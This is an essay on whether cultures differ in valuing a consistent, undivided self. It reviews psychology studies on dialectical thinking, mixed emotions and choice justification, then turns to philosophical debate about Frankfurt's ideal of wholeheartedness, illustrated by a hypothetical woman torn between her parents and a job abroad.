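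People in "the West" are not the most likely to describe themselves as consistent, but they might still value consistency most. A Swede, for example, may say that she behaves differently with different people and wish that she didn't. The analysis of 54 samples on cross-role variation gives some support to this idea, since inconsistent people were worse off by a wider margin in individualist cultures. Inconsistency may do more psychological harm in those cultures even though it is no rarer there. To find out where people value consistency most, researchers would have to ask about the ideal directly, in Santiago and Istanbul as well as in New York and Tokyo.

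### Two generations in China

People of different ages within the same country also differ greatly. In *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 272 students and 258 older adults, aged 43 to 70, who had grown up before or during the early years of China's opening to foreign trade and travel. Each participant looked at eight pictures, which showed either American symbols (such as the flag and Abraham Lincoln), Chinese symbols (such as Confucius and the Great Wall) or landscapes.

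Participants then looked at cartoons of a fish swimming in front of or behind a group, and rated possible reasons for its position, such as that it was leading the others or that they were chasing it. Earlier researchers had found that Americans tend to explain behaviour by an individual's character and Chinese people by the surroundings. The students preferred explanations from character more strongly after seeing American pictures (an average of 3.33 on a five-point scale) than after seeing Chinese ones (2.96). The pictures made no significant difference among the older adults. Wang and colleagues concluded that young people in China can now draw on both cultures' habits of thought.

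Finally, everyone completed a short version of the DSS, with these average scores from 1 to 7:

| Pictures | Students | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| American | 4.92 | 4.01 |
| Chinese | 4.69 | 4.19 |
| Landscapes | 4.75 | 3.83 |

Wang and colleagues had expected Chinese pictures to bring out a more dialectical self. Among the students, American pictures had that effect instead, and students in a smaller Hong Kong study also had their highest average score after American pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that the American pictures reminded students of two conflicting influences. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that bicultural Canadians were less dialectical when they felt their two cultures belonged together. But Wang and colleagues proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and the scale was unreliable. Even after they dropped five of its 14 items, alpha was only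 0.54 for the students and 0.52 for the older adults.

The gap between the generations is far larger than the effect of the pictures. Among people who saw only landscapes, the students scored 0.92 points higher than the older adults, or about one and a half standard deviations. In the earlier DSS study, the gap between Chinese and European American participants was about half that size in standard deviations. The direction is also surprising, because the students should have scored lower than their elders if Western films, brands and travel were making Chinese people less dialectical.

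This does not show that China is becoming more dialectical. Students may see themselves as changeable because they are young and their lives are changing, and the older group also differed in schooling and occupation. The 28-country analysis found no effect of age and no sign of change over two decades, and on that basis calls dialecticism a "deeply rooted, stable, and core cultural mindset". But most participants were students, so their ages varied little, and students in both 2005 and 2025 had grown up after China began to open. The analysis would therefore have produced much the same results whether or not older Chinese people thought differently.

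### Averages and individuals

Even a gap as wide as the one between these generations has many exceptions. In the landscape groups, the standard deviation was 0.57 for the students and 0.66 for the older adults. The difference between a randomly chosen student and a randomly chosen older adult averages 0.92, with a standard deviation of √(0.57² + 0.66²), or 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, the student would score higher about 85 times in 100 and the older adult about 15. A more reliable scale would probably show less overlap, because random error in the answers spreads out the scores in both groups.

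In the regional scores of Vignoles and his colleagues, Latin America and Asia are 1.64 units apart, but each unit is a standard deviation among the averages of cultural groups. Averages vary much less than individuals do, so people in the two regions probably overlap much more than a gap of 1.64 standard deviations would normally imply. If differences between groups accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in how consistent people say they are, a randomly chosen Latin American would describe herself as more consistent than a randomly chosen Asian about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 if the regions did not differ.

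## Do cultures differ over conflicting feelings, choices and ideals?

Cultures probably do differ here, but the differences are narrower than research on traits might suggest. Psychologists cannot easily observe people choosing between an ailing father and a career abroad, so they have mostly studied smaller conflicts, such as good and bad moods in the same week, mixed reviews of a hotel, or a choice between two CDs. A dialectical outlook seems to make some mixed evaluations easier to tolerate. But Japanese people also try to justify their choices, at least when other people are involved, and people who pursue goals they endorse tend to have higher wellbeing in both East Asia and the United States.

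### Good and bad feelings

In Western samples, people who often feel pleasant emotions tend to have fewer unpleasant ones, or at least no more than others. Schimmack, Diener and Oishi (2002) compared 38 countries in *Cultural Influences on the Relation between Pleasant Emotions and Unpleasant Emotions*. They found that frequent pleasant emotions predicted infrequent unpleasant ones less strongly in Asian countries with a dialectical tradition, and the researchers thought dialectical philosophy explained this better than collectivism did.

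However, someone who is often happy and often sad need not feel both at once. In *An Experience Sampling and Cross-Cultural Investigation* (2005), Scollon, Diener and colleagues had 386 students record their mood up to seven times a day for a week. Among the Japanese and Asian American students, those who felt more pleasant emotion over the week also felt more unpleasant emotion. Among the European American, Hispanic and Indian students, the two were unrelated. But when the researchers compared each student's mood from one moment to the next, they found a strong negative correlation between pleasant and unpleasant emotion in every group.

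Both results can hold for the same people. Suppose Ken rates his pleasant mood 6 and his unpleasant mood 2 at lunchtime, then 2 and 6 in the evening. His calmer friend Jun gives 3 and 1, then 1 and 3. Ken averages 4 for both kinds of feeling and Jun averages 2, so the man with more pleasant feelings also has more unpleasant ones. Yet each man felt mainly one kind whenever he was asked. A habit of rating every emotion highly would also raise both of Ken's averages.

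Yik (2007), in *Culture gender and the bipolarity of momentary affect*, describes a bolder view, that a person's cultural tradition determines how pleasure and displeasure are related. The moment-by-moment results are hard to reconcile with this view. They also make the 38-country finding weak evidence about inner conflict, because a person whose moods alternate may want the same thing throughout.

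*Cultural Differences in Mixed Emotions* reports how 160 Americans and 158 Chinese people responded to two situations that produce both pleasure and displeasure, one mostly pleasant and one mostly unpleasant. A standard measure of mixed emotion is the rating of the weaker feeling, so someone who rates pleasure 5 and displeasure 2 scores 2. The two nationalities hardly differed on this measure, but they did differ in how uncomfortable they were. The Chinese participants were slightly more uncomfortable in the mostly pleasant situation (a correlation of 0.18 between discomfort and nationality), and the Americans were clearly more uncomfortable in the mostly unpleasant one (0.37).

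Greater tolerance of mixed feelings would not by itself explain this pattern, because it should have made Chinese people more comfortable in both situations. Another possible explanation is that people who expect fortunes to reverse may be uneasy when things go well and hopeful when they go badly. The published correlations only partly support this, since they imply that dialectical thinking accounts for about half of the national difference in the pleasant situation and none of it in the unpleasant one, where the difference was larger.

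### Mixed attitudes

A mixed attitude lasts longer than a mixed feeling, so it is a little closer to Naomi's trouble. Lam and Cross (2022), in *Dialecticism in romantic relationships*, found that Chinese participants were more likely than European Americans to hold both positive and negative attitudes towards their partner and their relationship. Psychologists call this ambivalence, but it is not what Frankfurt means by the word. The difference appeared on both direct questions and indirect measures, which makes modesty a less likely explanation.

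What people do about their ambivalence may matter more than how much of it they have. Ng, Hynie and MacDonald (2012), in *Culture Moderates the Pliability of Ambivalent Attitudes*, studied 131 European Canadian and 87 East Asian Canadian students. They chose two subjects, dormitories and silk, partly because an earlier group of students had been more ambivalent about dormitories. Students rated the good and bad sides of each separately, from 1 to 4, and the researchers scored their ambivalence with this formula:

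ambivalence = (P + N) / 2 − |P − N|

P is the positive rating and N is the negative one. A student who rates both 4 scores 4, and one who rates them 4 and 1 scores −0.5. Someone with no feelings rates both 1 and scores 1, so this formula is less likely than the one for opposite traits to count indifference as contradiction.

The students then read an essay meant to change their minds about each topic. The more ambivalent European Canadians changed their attitudes more, but ambivalence made no such difference among the East Asian Canadians. Psychologists usually explain the Western pattern by saying that ambivalence is unpleasant and a persuasive essay offers a way to resolve it. If so, the East Asian Canadians may have felt less need to resolve theirs. But attitude change is an indirect sign of discomfort, and few people are deeply troubled by mixed feelings about silk.

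In *Every coin has two sides*, Pang, Keh and colleagues (2017) measured discomfort itself, and tried to induce a dialectical outlook instead of looking for people who already had one. Participants read pairs of research findings that seemed to conflict. Half of them explained how both findings could be plausible, which was meant to encourage dialectical thinking. The others chose the more plausible finding and explained why.

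Everyone then imagined making a purchase, such as booking the last room in a Miami hotel, and read six customer reviews, either all good or half good and half bad. Participants rated how agitated, tense and anxious they felt, from 1 to 7. In the third experiment, some of those who saw only good reviews read ten instead of six, which made no difference.

| Participants | Reviews | Discomfort after explaining both findings | Discomfort after choosing one |
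|---|---|---|---|
| 117 American students | Mixed | 2.57 | 3.22 |
| | All good | 3.01 | 2.24 |
| 110 Chinese students | Mixed | 1.87 | 2.98 |
| | All good | 3.27 | 2.59 |
| 190 people in China, recruited online | Mixed | 3.07 | 3.82 |
| | All good | 2.65 | 2.03 |

The participants who had explained both findings were more comfortable with mixed reviews and less comfortable with uniformly good ones. All six differences fit this pattern, though two fell just short of statistical significance. Pang and colleagues think dialectical thinkers suspect that a product with only good reviews has another side that nobody has mentioned. On this explanation, dialectical thinkers are as capable of doubt as anyone, but different things prompt it.

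These experiments are weaker evidence of differences between countries than Pang and colleagues suggest. They write of "dialectical (Eastern)" and "nondialectical (Western)" consumers, but they never compared Americans with Chinese people directly. The exercise worked in much the same way in both places, which is better evidence that people anywhere can take up either outlook. Every group also did some version of the exercise, so it is unclear which version had the effect. Explaining both findings may have calmed people, or choosing between them may have made people more prone to worry about being wrong.

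Pang and colleagues also found that, when participants who had read mixed reviews could put off the decision, 54 per cent of those who had explained both findings put it off, compared with 78 per cent of those who had chosen one. In a fourth experiment, 239 Chinese students had to decide at once whether to take the hotel room, and again a week later. Among students who had read mixed reviews, 7 of the 33 who had explained both findings changed their minds, compared with 17 of the 33 who had chosen one. The first group had also felt, when they first decided, that the matter was closer to settled.

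This is the most interesting result for the question of wholeheartedness, because accepting the hotel's good and bad points seems to have helped people stop thinking about it. Tolerating mixed evaluations might therefore make a person's will more settled. But only about half of the students answered the second time, and a hotel room is easy to forget. Naomi would be reminded of what she had given up whenever her father needed help, or whenever she didn't hear from him.

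Other evidence points the other way. In *Of Mice and Culture*, Morio and his co-authors used a computer mouse to track people's judgements as they made them. Japanese participants' judgements fluctuated more than American participants' and took longer to settle, and differences in dialectical self-views statistically accounted for this. Perhaps dialectical thinkers waver more before a decision and less after it, but the two studies' tasks are too different to establish this.

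### Justifying a choice

Festinger's followers have often used the free-choice task, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, to study what people do after a decision. A participant rates several items, chooses between two that she likes about equally, and then rates them all again. North Americans usually come to like the chosen item more and the rejected one less, as if to assure themselves that they chose well. Researchers call the change in the gap between the two items' ratings the spread of alternatives. Someone who talks herself into her choice is resolving a doubt about which of two things to want, so the task has more to do with a divided will than trait ratings do.

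Heine and Lehman (1997), in *Culture, Dissonance, and Self-Affirmation*, ran this experiment in Vancouver with 66 Canadians and 64 young Japanese people, most of whom had been abroad for only a few months. Participants picked the ten CDs they would most like to own from a list of 40, marked on a 118-millimetre line how much they thought they would like each one, and ranked them. The researchers then let them choose between two CDs from the middle of their ranking, usually the fifth and sixth. Before choosing, some participants received made-up personality test results, either flattering or unflattering.

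Canadians who received no test results showed a spread of 9 millimetres. The spread was 16 millimetres after unflattering results and too small to distinguish from zero after flattering ones. This fits the theory that people justify a choice to protect their good opinion of themselves, and need to do so less when they have just heard something good about themselves. The Japanese participants showed no significant spread in any condition, although the unflattering results made them feel at least as bad as the Canadians. Their second ratings differed from their first by as much as the Canadians' did, but in no consistent direction, so a habit of staying near the middle of the line does not explain the result.

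Heine and Lehman doubted that choosing a CD mattered enough to an interdependent self to cause dissonance. They suggested that a Japanese person who freely chose not to help her parents might well feel something like it. That is very nearly Naomi's case, but it would be unkind to test this by experiment.

Later researchers brought other people into the task more gently. In *Is There Any “Free” Choice?* (2004), Kitayama, Snibbe, Markus and Suzuki reminded some participants of people who mattered to them with a questionnaire about those people. In the last of four experiments, they merely let participants see some schematic faces. Japanese participants justified their choices when they had such a reminder but showed no sign of doing so otherwise. European Americans justified their choices either way.

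Hoshino-Browne and colleagues (2005), in *On the Cultural Guises of Cognitive Dissonance*, had people choose either for themselves or for a friend. European Canadians justified their choices more when they chose for themselves. Asian Canadians, and in a second experiment Japanese participants, did so more when they chose for a friend. Apparently, they were more troubled by choosing the wrong present for a friend than the wrong lunch for themselves. These results suggest that people with interdependent selves do feel dissonance, but over different things, whereas Markus and Kitayama had suspected in 1991 that they would feel little.

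In 2010, Chen and Risen described a statistical problem with all of this. A first rating is never exact. Suppose Naomi marks two albums at 60 millimetres, though on most days she would have put one at 65 and the other at 55. When she has to choose, she will probably take the one she likes more. If she then rates them at 65 and 55, the researcher records a spread of 10 millimetres, although her liking for each album hasn't changed.

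Still, choosing seems to change what people like. Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose between faces and sometimes secretly gave them the one they had rejected as if they had picked it. Participants noticed no more than a third of these exchanges. Afterwards they chose the originally rejected faces more often and found them more attractive. Chen and Risen's objection cannot explain this, because the participants had actually preferred the other face. Enisman and colleagues (2021) also found a real effect when they pooled free-choice experiments designed to avoid the problem.

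The comparison between cultures is harder to defend. The size of the false spread depends on how closely people's choices reflect what they like. If Canadians took the album they preferred, while Japanese visitors chose more casually, the Canadians would show a larger spread even if neither group justified its choices. Heine and Lehman's figures don't suggest this, since 59 per cent of the Japanese participants and 52 per cent of the Canadians chose the CD they had first rated higher. But this check relies on the same inexact ratings that produce the false spread.

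Comparisons within one country are safer because the false spread should be about the same for Japanese participants who were reminded of other people and those who were not, unless the reminder made them choose more carefully. The evidence that other people's presence matters to Japanese participants is therefore stronger than the evidence that they feel no need to justify a private choice.

### Actual and ideal selves

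People can also be at odds with themselves by falling short of who they want to be. *Self-Discrepancy* (Higgins, 1987) distinguished the actual self from the ideal self, the person one would like to be, and the ought self, the person one has a duty to be. Each of these selves can be seen from one's own standpoint or that of someone important, such as a parent. Higgins predicted that people would feel disappointed and sad when they fell short of their ideals, and anxious when they fell short of their duties.

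In *Culture, Self-Discrepancies, and Self-Satisfaction* (1999), Heine and Lehman compared the gap between actual and ideal selves among students in Japan and Canada. The Japanese students reported larger gaps, but their gaps were less closely related to depression. One explanation is that Japanese students see their shortcomings as something to work on, while Canadians see them as failures. In *Is There a Universal Need for Positive Self-Regard?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues similarly argued that much in Japanese culture does not fit the assumption that everyone needs to think well of themselves.

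Modesty could produce the same two findings. A student who rates herself low out of politeness will report a gap she doesn't feel, so it won't depress her. If enough Japanese students did this, their average reported gap would be larger and its link with depression weaker.

Even taken at face value, the result concerns distance from an ideal, and a person can be far from an ideal without being ambivalent about it. A beginner at the piano may know she plays badly and have no doubt that she wants to play well. Yudkowsky's phrase about being "more the people we wished we were" fits the beginner much better than it fits Naomi, who has two ideals and moves away from one whenever she moves towards the other.

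Culture also affects the content of people's ideals. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai calls the feelings people would like to have their ideal affect. Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, found that European Americans valued feeling excited more, and feeling calm less, than Hong Kong Chinese participants did. A meta-analysis by Tsai and colleagues (2025), covering more than 31,000 people, confirmed that culture shapes ideal affect more than the feelings people actually have.

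That is a reason to be careful with the studies of mood, because two groups could have nearly the same feelings from day to day and still disagree about which of them to cultivate. But wanting to be calm is no more conflicted than wanting to be excited, so the finding is about which ideals people hold and doesn't show how they cope when two ideals clash. In the 2006 study, a wider gap between ideal and actual feelings went with more depression in every group, including the Hong Kong participants, who evidently still minded falling short of their ideal even though it was a different one.

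### Goals people stand behind

The research that comes nearest to wholeheartedness asks people why they pursue their goals. Sheldon and colleagues (2004), in *Self-Concordance and Subjective Well-Being in Four Cultures*, studied people in the United States, China, South Korea and Taiwan. A goal is self-concordant, in their terms, if a person pursues it because it fits her own interests and values. Psychologists measure this by having people list their goals and rate several reasons for pursuing each one. They add up the ratings for enjoying a goal and believing in it, then subtract the ratings for outside pressure and for guilt. Naomi might answer like this, on a scale from 1 to 7:

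| Reason | Caring for her parents | Taking the job abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Other people expect it | 2 | 1 |
| She would feel guilty otherwise | 2 | 1 |
| She believes it matters | 7 | 6 |
| She enjoys it | 5 | 6 |
| Score | 8 | 10 |

People with more self-concordant goals reported higher wellbeing in the United States, China, South Korea and Taiwan. The Chinese and South Korean samples were as self-concordant as the American one, and only the Taiwanese sample scored somewhat lower. These levels would not be expected if East Asians lived mainly by other people's expectations. The link between self-concordance and wellbeing also contrasts with findings on identity consistency, which was often more weakly linked to wellbeing in East Asia. A Korean student may describe herself differently at home and at university and still be happier for pursuing aims she believes in.

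The scoring could understate how self-concordant some people are. It counts other people's expectations as outside pressure, but a daughter who thinks a good life includes doing what her parents hope for may give "other people expect it" a 7 and mean it as an endorsement. Her score would fall even though she fully supports the goal. If this happened often in the Asian samples, they were more self-concordant than their scores indicate. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as in most research on wellbeing, since happy people may find it easier to believe in what they are doing.

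The larger problem is that the questionnaire measures each goal separately. Naomi believes in both caring for her parents and the job, so both goals score well, and a researcher who averaged the scores would place her among the people who most fully endorse their goals. But no answer in the table shows which one she would give up.

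## What does wholeheartedness ask of a person?

A wholehearted person knows which of her desires she stands behind. She may still have the others, and may be loud in one place and quiet in another. Naomi is not wholehearted yet, because she believes in both caring for her parents and taking the job abroad, and has not settled which comes first. Harry Frankfurt worked for more than thirty years on what it would take for someone like her to settle this, and why she is worse off until she does.

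### Taking a side

Frankfurt began with two drug addicts in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). The first craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. When he gives in, he acts on a desire he has sided against. The second has the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt called him a wanton. The wanton isn't ambivalent, since he has taken no side, but he isn't wholehearted either.

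Peeters describes a difficulty with higher-order desires in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. If settling a conflict between two ordinary desires takes a second-order desire, a conflict between second-order desires seems to require a third-order one, and so on without end. Naomi might want to be moved by love for her parents and also want to be moved by her ambition. A third-order desire about those two desires could conflict with another third-order desire.

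Frankfurt's *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) compares wholeheartedness to checking arithmetic. Someone adds up a column of figures, checks the total and gets the same result. He could keep checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary for him to stop, because he is confident that more checking would change nothing. In the same way, a person can commit herself to a desire, believing that further reflection would not change her mind.

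She can do this by ranking the competing desires, or by rejecting one of them so completely that it has no rank. In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt illustrated outright rejection by imagining a sudden desire to kill his own much-loved son. He argued that the desire, though real, gives him no reason to act on it, not even a weak one. If Naomi chose her parents, she would hardly reject the job in this way. She would rank it second, and might apply again if her father recovered. Several objections to Frankfurt depend on whether a wholehearted person has to reject the losing desire or may rank it lower.

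A person may also find that she can't carry out a decision. In a later essay, Frankfurt described a mother who decides, after careful thought, to give up her child for adoption, but finds when the moment comes that she can't go through with it. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he therefore relied on satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire, in his sense, when she has no inclination to change her condition, even if she isn't pleased about it. Frankfurt's lectures allow for people who consent to their motives "in weary resignation". Holton (2009), in lecture notes titled *Identification*, likewise reads the 1987 essay as being about accepting a desire, which a person can do without endorsing it.

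A person can be wholehearted even if a desire she has decided against stays as strong as ever. A woman who has given up smoking can want a cigarette every day for ten years and be wholehearted throughout, as long as she never wonders whether to side with the craving.

Frankfurt also distinguished caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone who cares about her father wants to go on caring and would feel it as a lapse if she stopped, whereas she wouldn't mind losing a desire to flick away a crumb. In "The Dear Self", the last chapter of *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt concluded that being wholehearted in what one loves is the same as loving oneself. He had begun by asking which desires are a person's own and later recommended wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health, which is a large shift, as the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon has noted. A reader can accept much of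 what Frankfurt wrote about owning one's desires and still doubt the ideal.

### Why be undivided?

Frankfurt thought a divided will defeats action. Naomi might accept the job, think of her father and withdraw, then regret withdrawing and apply again. Whether she ends up going or staying, she acts against something she endorses.

As a claim about behaviour, this is weaker than it sounds, because plenty of people act decisively with a heavy heart. A divided woman could toss a coin, get on the plane and do the job well. She would waver only if each side of her kept regaining control, and psychologists would have to study how often that happens, since a definition can't settle it. *In praise of ambivalence* (Coates, 2023) has a chapter on ambivalence without self-defeat.

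Frankfurt had another reason, which doesn't depend on whether Naomi wavers. On his account, a choice is fully a person's own when it comes from the desire they stand behind. If Naomi stands behind both desires, there is no settled answer to what she really wants, and whichever she acts on, she acts for only part of herself. That would still be true if tossing the coin got her onto the plane.

In the lectures, Frankfurt connected wholeheartedness with freedom. A person acts freely when she does what she wants to do, and her will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. He thought nobody could conceive of more freedom than a wholehearted person has. He also took up Spinoza's remark that the highest good we can hope for is a kind of acquiescence to oneself. People can step back from their desires and judge them, which divides them in a way that other animals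 are not divided, and accepting what they find makes them whole again.

He did not claim that wholeheartedness is enough for a good life. A wholehearted person may suffer terribly and fail at what she tries to do. The unity he described is also "purely structural", so it does not depend on what a person wants, and a contented torturer might be as wholehearted as a contented nurse.

### Which inconsistencies does the ideal rule out?

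Naomi can be wholehearted and still have a contradictory view of herself. She can be glad that she is lively at parties and reserved with strangers, with no second thoughts about either. She can also behave differently with her parents and her friends. She may be quiet at home because she respects her parents and loud elsewhere because she enjoys it, and these motives need not conflict. She would be ambivalent about her quietness if she both despised it as cowardice and cherished it as respect, but a woman who was quiet everywhere could feel the same ambivalence.

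Frankfurt's account allows people to change over the years, so a careless person can become careful. But caring about something includes wanting to go on caring about it. If Naomi were devoted to her father one month and to her career the next, with no sense of having dropped anything, Frankfurt would say that she had never really cared about either. She could still change her mind for a reason, since wanting to go on caring doesn't rule out reconsidering.

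Naomi's remaining conflict, over her parents and the job, may not count either. In 1992 Frankfurt used "ambivalence" only for cases where two tendencies of a person's will oppose each other by their nature, not merely because of circumstances. If Naomi would gladly do both once her father recovered or her employer opened an office near his house, then circumstances have given her a painful choice, but her will isn't divided in this strict sense.

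Her ideals could be harder to reconcile. Suppose she wants to be a daughter for whom family always comes first, and also a woman who lets nobody else's needs decide where she lives. No new office would allow her to be both. If she endorses each ideal, and each requires her to reject the other, she is a clear case of what Frankfurt called "a disease of the will".

### The Rat Man

Velleman (2020) argues in *Self to Self* that Frankfurt's cure for this disease looks a good deal like what makes some people ill. His essay *Identification and Identity*, first published in 2001, draws on one of Freud's patients, known as the Rat Man, who desperately loved his father and also violently hated him. According to Freud, the man acknowledged the love and disowned the hatred. He often thought of harm coming to his father but insisted that these were only "trains of thought" and not wishes. When he first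 told Freud about the worst of his thoughts, he broke off to say that they were entirely foreign to him. He also repeatedly did things and then undid them.

Velleman argues that the patient suffered more from keeping his love and hatred apart than from having both, because hatred that never mixes with love cannot soften. In Velleman's view, the patient should have accepted the hostility as part of himself.

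Velleman suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to so many people because they are frightened. Someone who is angry with a person she loves may fear that the anger will destroy the love. She would find it comforting to think that the love is part of her nature and that she can keep the anger outside herself. Velleman compares this with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a café waiter who plays at being nothing more than a waiter. A son who is afraid of hating his parents can similarly imagine that he is nothing but his love for them.

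Velleman accepts that a comforting belief may still be true, but he complains that Frankfurt never gave a convincing reason for the strongest form of his view, which is that some of a person's concerns are so essential that she would stop being the same person without them. Frankfurt's example was Agamemnon, who had to sacrifice either his daughter or the army he commanded. Frankfurt thought the choice destroyed him, so that in a sense the man he had been no longer existed. But in the legend Agamemnon's wife murders him for it years later, and as Velleman points out, the story would lose much of its power if the man she killed were not the man who had sacrificed their daughter. A person in such a crisis loses her picture of herself, and in time she can make another. This seems right, and it means that nobody needs to be wholehearted to survive. It does not affect Frankfurt's more modest claim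 that a divided person's choices express only part of her.

The Rat Man is weaker evidence. He was one patient, described by an analyst with a theory to defend. Velleman himself notes that Frankfurt recommended rejecting a desire consciously, whereas this man hid the meaning of his hatred from himself. A defender of Frankfurt can also separate feelings from the will. The Rat Man could have admitted that he hated his father, talked about it at length, and still had no doubt that he did not want to act on his hatred. Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, defends a version of wholeheartedness that leaves room for mixed emotions, and thinks that Frankfurt's earlier work supports it best.

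Davenport concedes that Frankfurt was unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression, and Frankfurt's 2004 lectures support this. In them, he describes people putting up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against desires they can't accept, sometimes without being aware of it. Velleman's warning applies to that passage, but hardly to Naomi if she openly ranks the job below her parents and keeps talking about how much she wanted it.

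Forgiveness is a harder case for this defence. Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, argues that an important kind of forgiveness inherently involves ambivalence. Suppose Naomi forgives her father for years of harshness. She can't disown her resentment, because she believes that he wronged her and that resentment is a fitting response. If she stopped believing that, she would be excusing him rather than forgiving him. On Davenport's approach, her will could still be united as long as she had no doubt about how she meant to treat him. That is plausible for someone who has finished forgiving. Someone halfway through may have a divided will, and it isn't obvious that anything is wrong with her.

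### Valuing what cannot go together

In *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*, Patricia Marino (2011) argues that people can value incompatible things without being irrational. If someone believes both that it is raining and that it isn't, one of those beliefs has to be false. But Naomi can want to be both a devoted daughter and an independent woman without being mistaken about either, because both may be worth being.

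This also casts doubt on the condition that Frankfurt added in 1992. Suppose Naomi values two things but can't have both. Frankfurt would say that she is unlucky if the reason is that her father fell ill at the wrong time, but that her will is diseased if the reason is that no possible life contains both. Yet she loses something she values in either case, and her reasoning is no worse in the second.

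Frankfurt could accept much of this. In his second lecture, he distinguished judging something valuable from caring about it. People reasonably take no interest in many things they consider valuable, because those things don't fit into their lives. So Naomi could still admire independent women after she had stopped trying to be one. However, Marino is writing about desires that people endorse, not things they admire from a distance. Frankfurt's distinction describes an attitude Naomi might come to have, but it doesn't show that she was irrational before then.

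Logi Gunnarsson's *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014) makes the bolder claim that people sometimes have to be radically ambivalent to be true to themselves. Gunnarsson criticises Velleman too for demanding more unity than people need. If Naomi really is committed to both ideals, announcing that family comes first might bring her some peace, but it would give a false account of her. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues from cases in which ambivalence adds to a person's wellbeing. Naomi's doubts might, for example, make her a better friend to people who chose the other life.

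The natural reply is that describing a condition honestly doesn't make it good. A patient should tell her doctor about her fever, and the doctor should still try to bring it down. Frankfurt would agree that Naomi can't become wholehearted by announcing that she is, because he thought people cannot start or stop loving something by an act of will. He could want her to be honest about her ambivalence and also hope that it ends.

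But a patient loses nothing she cares about when her fever goes, whereas Naomi can become wholehearted only if she stops endorsing one of her ideals. If both ideals deserve her loyalty, her division is an accurate response to her situation. Frankfurt would reject this conclusion. In the lectures he argues that nothing is important in itself, and that things matter to a person only because of what she cares about. On that view, neither ideal deserves Naomi's loyalty independently of her caring about it, so she would not be overlooking anything if she came to care about only one.

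This is the main point of disagreement between the two sides, and Frankfurt's own account of caring creates a problem for his position. On that account, to care about something is to want to go on caring about it. If Naomi cares about both ideals, she doesn't want to lose either, so she has reason to resist the cure. She might be glad of it afterwards, but by then she would no longer care about what she had lost.

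### People who live in several worlds

In *Playfulness, "World"-Travelling, and Loving Perception* (1987), María Lugones, an Argentine-born philosopher who worked in the United States, tried to understand why she was a playful person to some people and a serious one to others. She considered whether she was simply ill at ease in some company, but rejected that explanation. She concluded that she really was both playful and not playful, a different person in different "worlds", and that neither was an act. Frankfurt could accept the difference in manner whether or not she was literally a different person in each "world". It is cross-role inconsistency, and a person can be wholehearted about being playful in one place and serious in another.

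Her 1990 essay *Hispaneando y lesbiando* presents a harder case. Lugones belonged to a Hispanic community that condemned lesbians and to a lesbian community in which Hispanic culture had little place. She did not know whether she could bring the two parts of her life together, or whether that would be desirable. But she thought neither had to exclude the other as long as she did not insist on being a unified self.

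A defender of Frankfurt could answer that Lugones may have been wholehearted all along. She loved both communities, and other people's intolerance set them against each other. More tolerant neighbours would have removed the conflict, so under the 1992 condition it was not ambivalence. This is a good reply, and it implies that nobody should have told her to pick a side in order to be whole. A harder case for Frankfurt is someone who grew up with a community's ideals and still stands behind them, including one that condemns her. Her will is divided, and she can become wholehearted only by disowning part of her upbringing or part of how she lives now. A person whose neighbours approve of everything she wants does not face this demand.

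*Hispaneando y lesbiando*, like several other works, treats a divided self as something to live with. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* objects that the ideal of wholeheartedness turns ambivalence and conflict into defects of character. It proposes instead an ideal of humility, in which people understand the self as multiple and precarious. Such humility might spare a divided person some shame, but she would still have to decide what to do, and Frankfurt could fairly ask whose decision it would be.

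### Can a person be wholehearted about staying divided?

Suppose Naomi stops trying to choose between her ideals. She wants to be both the devoted daughter and the independent woman, knows that no life would allow both, and is at peace with wanting both. She seems wholehearted under the 1992 account of satisfaction, because she has no inclination to change her condition. But she isn't wholehearted under the account in the lectures, which requires that a person's motive meet no opposition from "any desire at any higher order". Naomi's desires about which person to be still oppose each other, even though she is calm about the conflict.

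If that attitude were enough, the ideal would have very little content. Someone who was merely no longer bothered by a conflict would count as just as wholehearted as someone who had made a decision. Frankfurt's objections to a divided will would also still apply to Naomi. Being calm would not help her decide what to tell the employer, and either answer would go against something she endorses. Frankfurt accepted that a person may sometimes be better off ambivalent, but he denied that anyone could want to be ambivalent for its own sake.

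Accepting the division could still do her some good, because she can stop being ashamed of being torn even if she hasn't chosen.

She may also be less divided than she sounds. If she is waiting for her father's test results, she can be wholehearted about waiting. If she is content to spend half of each year abroad and half at home, she has given up both ideals in their strict form and settled on a third. Or she may stay with her parents, think of the other life as a real loss, and have no wish to reopen the question. If a person can be wholehearted while ranking a desire lower without disowning it, Naomi is wholehearted in this last case, although someone who heard only her regrets could easily think she wasn't.

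## Is the unified self a Western ideal?

The wish for an undivided mind is not unique to the West. Confucian scholars in China and Korea worked towards it for centuries, while several admired Western writers were happy to contradict themselves. Traditions differ more over what a person has to unify, and why she should want to, than over whether unity is desirable. The belief that unity is a Western concern owes much to anthropologists who were comparing ideas of what a person is.

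### The peculiar Western self

In *From the Native's Point of View*, a lecture on Java, Bali and Morocco, Clifford Geertz (1974) said that Westerners think of a person as a bounded, unique, more or less integrated whole, set apart from other people and from its surroundings. He called this "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures". Markus and Kitayama opened their 1991 theory of independent and interdependent selves to a famous objection when they quoted this remark.

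Geertz studied the words, names and customs with which people described themselves and one another, rather than trying to imagine himself in their place. In Java, people thought of inner feeling and outward behaviour as separate realms. They believed a person should make both smooth, the first by meditation and the second by etiquette. Geertz met a young man there whose wife had suddenly died. The man said that one had to "be smooth inside and out". He greeted everyone with a fixed smile, apologised for his wife's absence and tried to flatten out his grief with mystical exercises.

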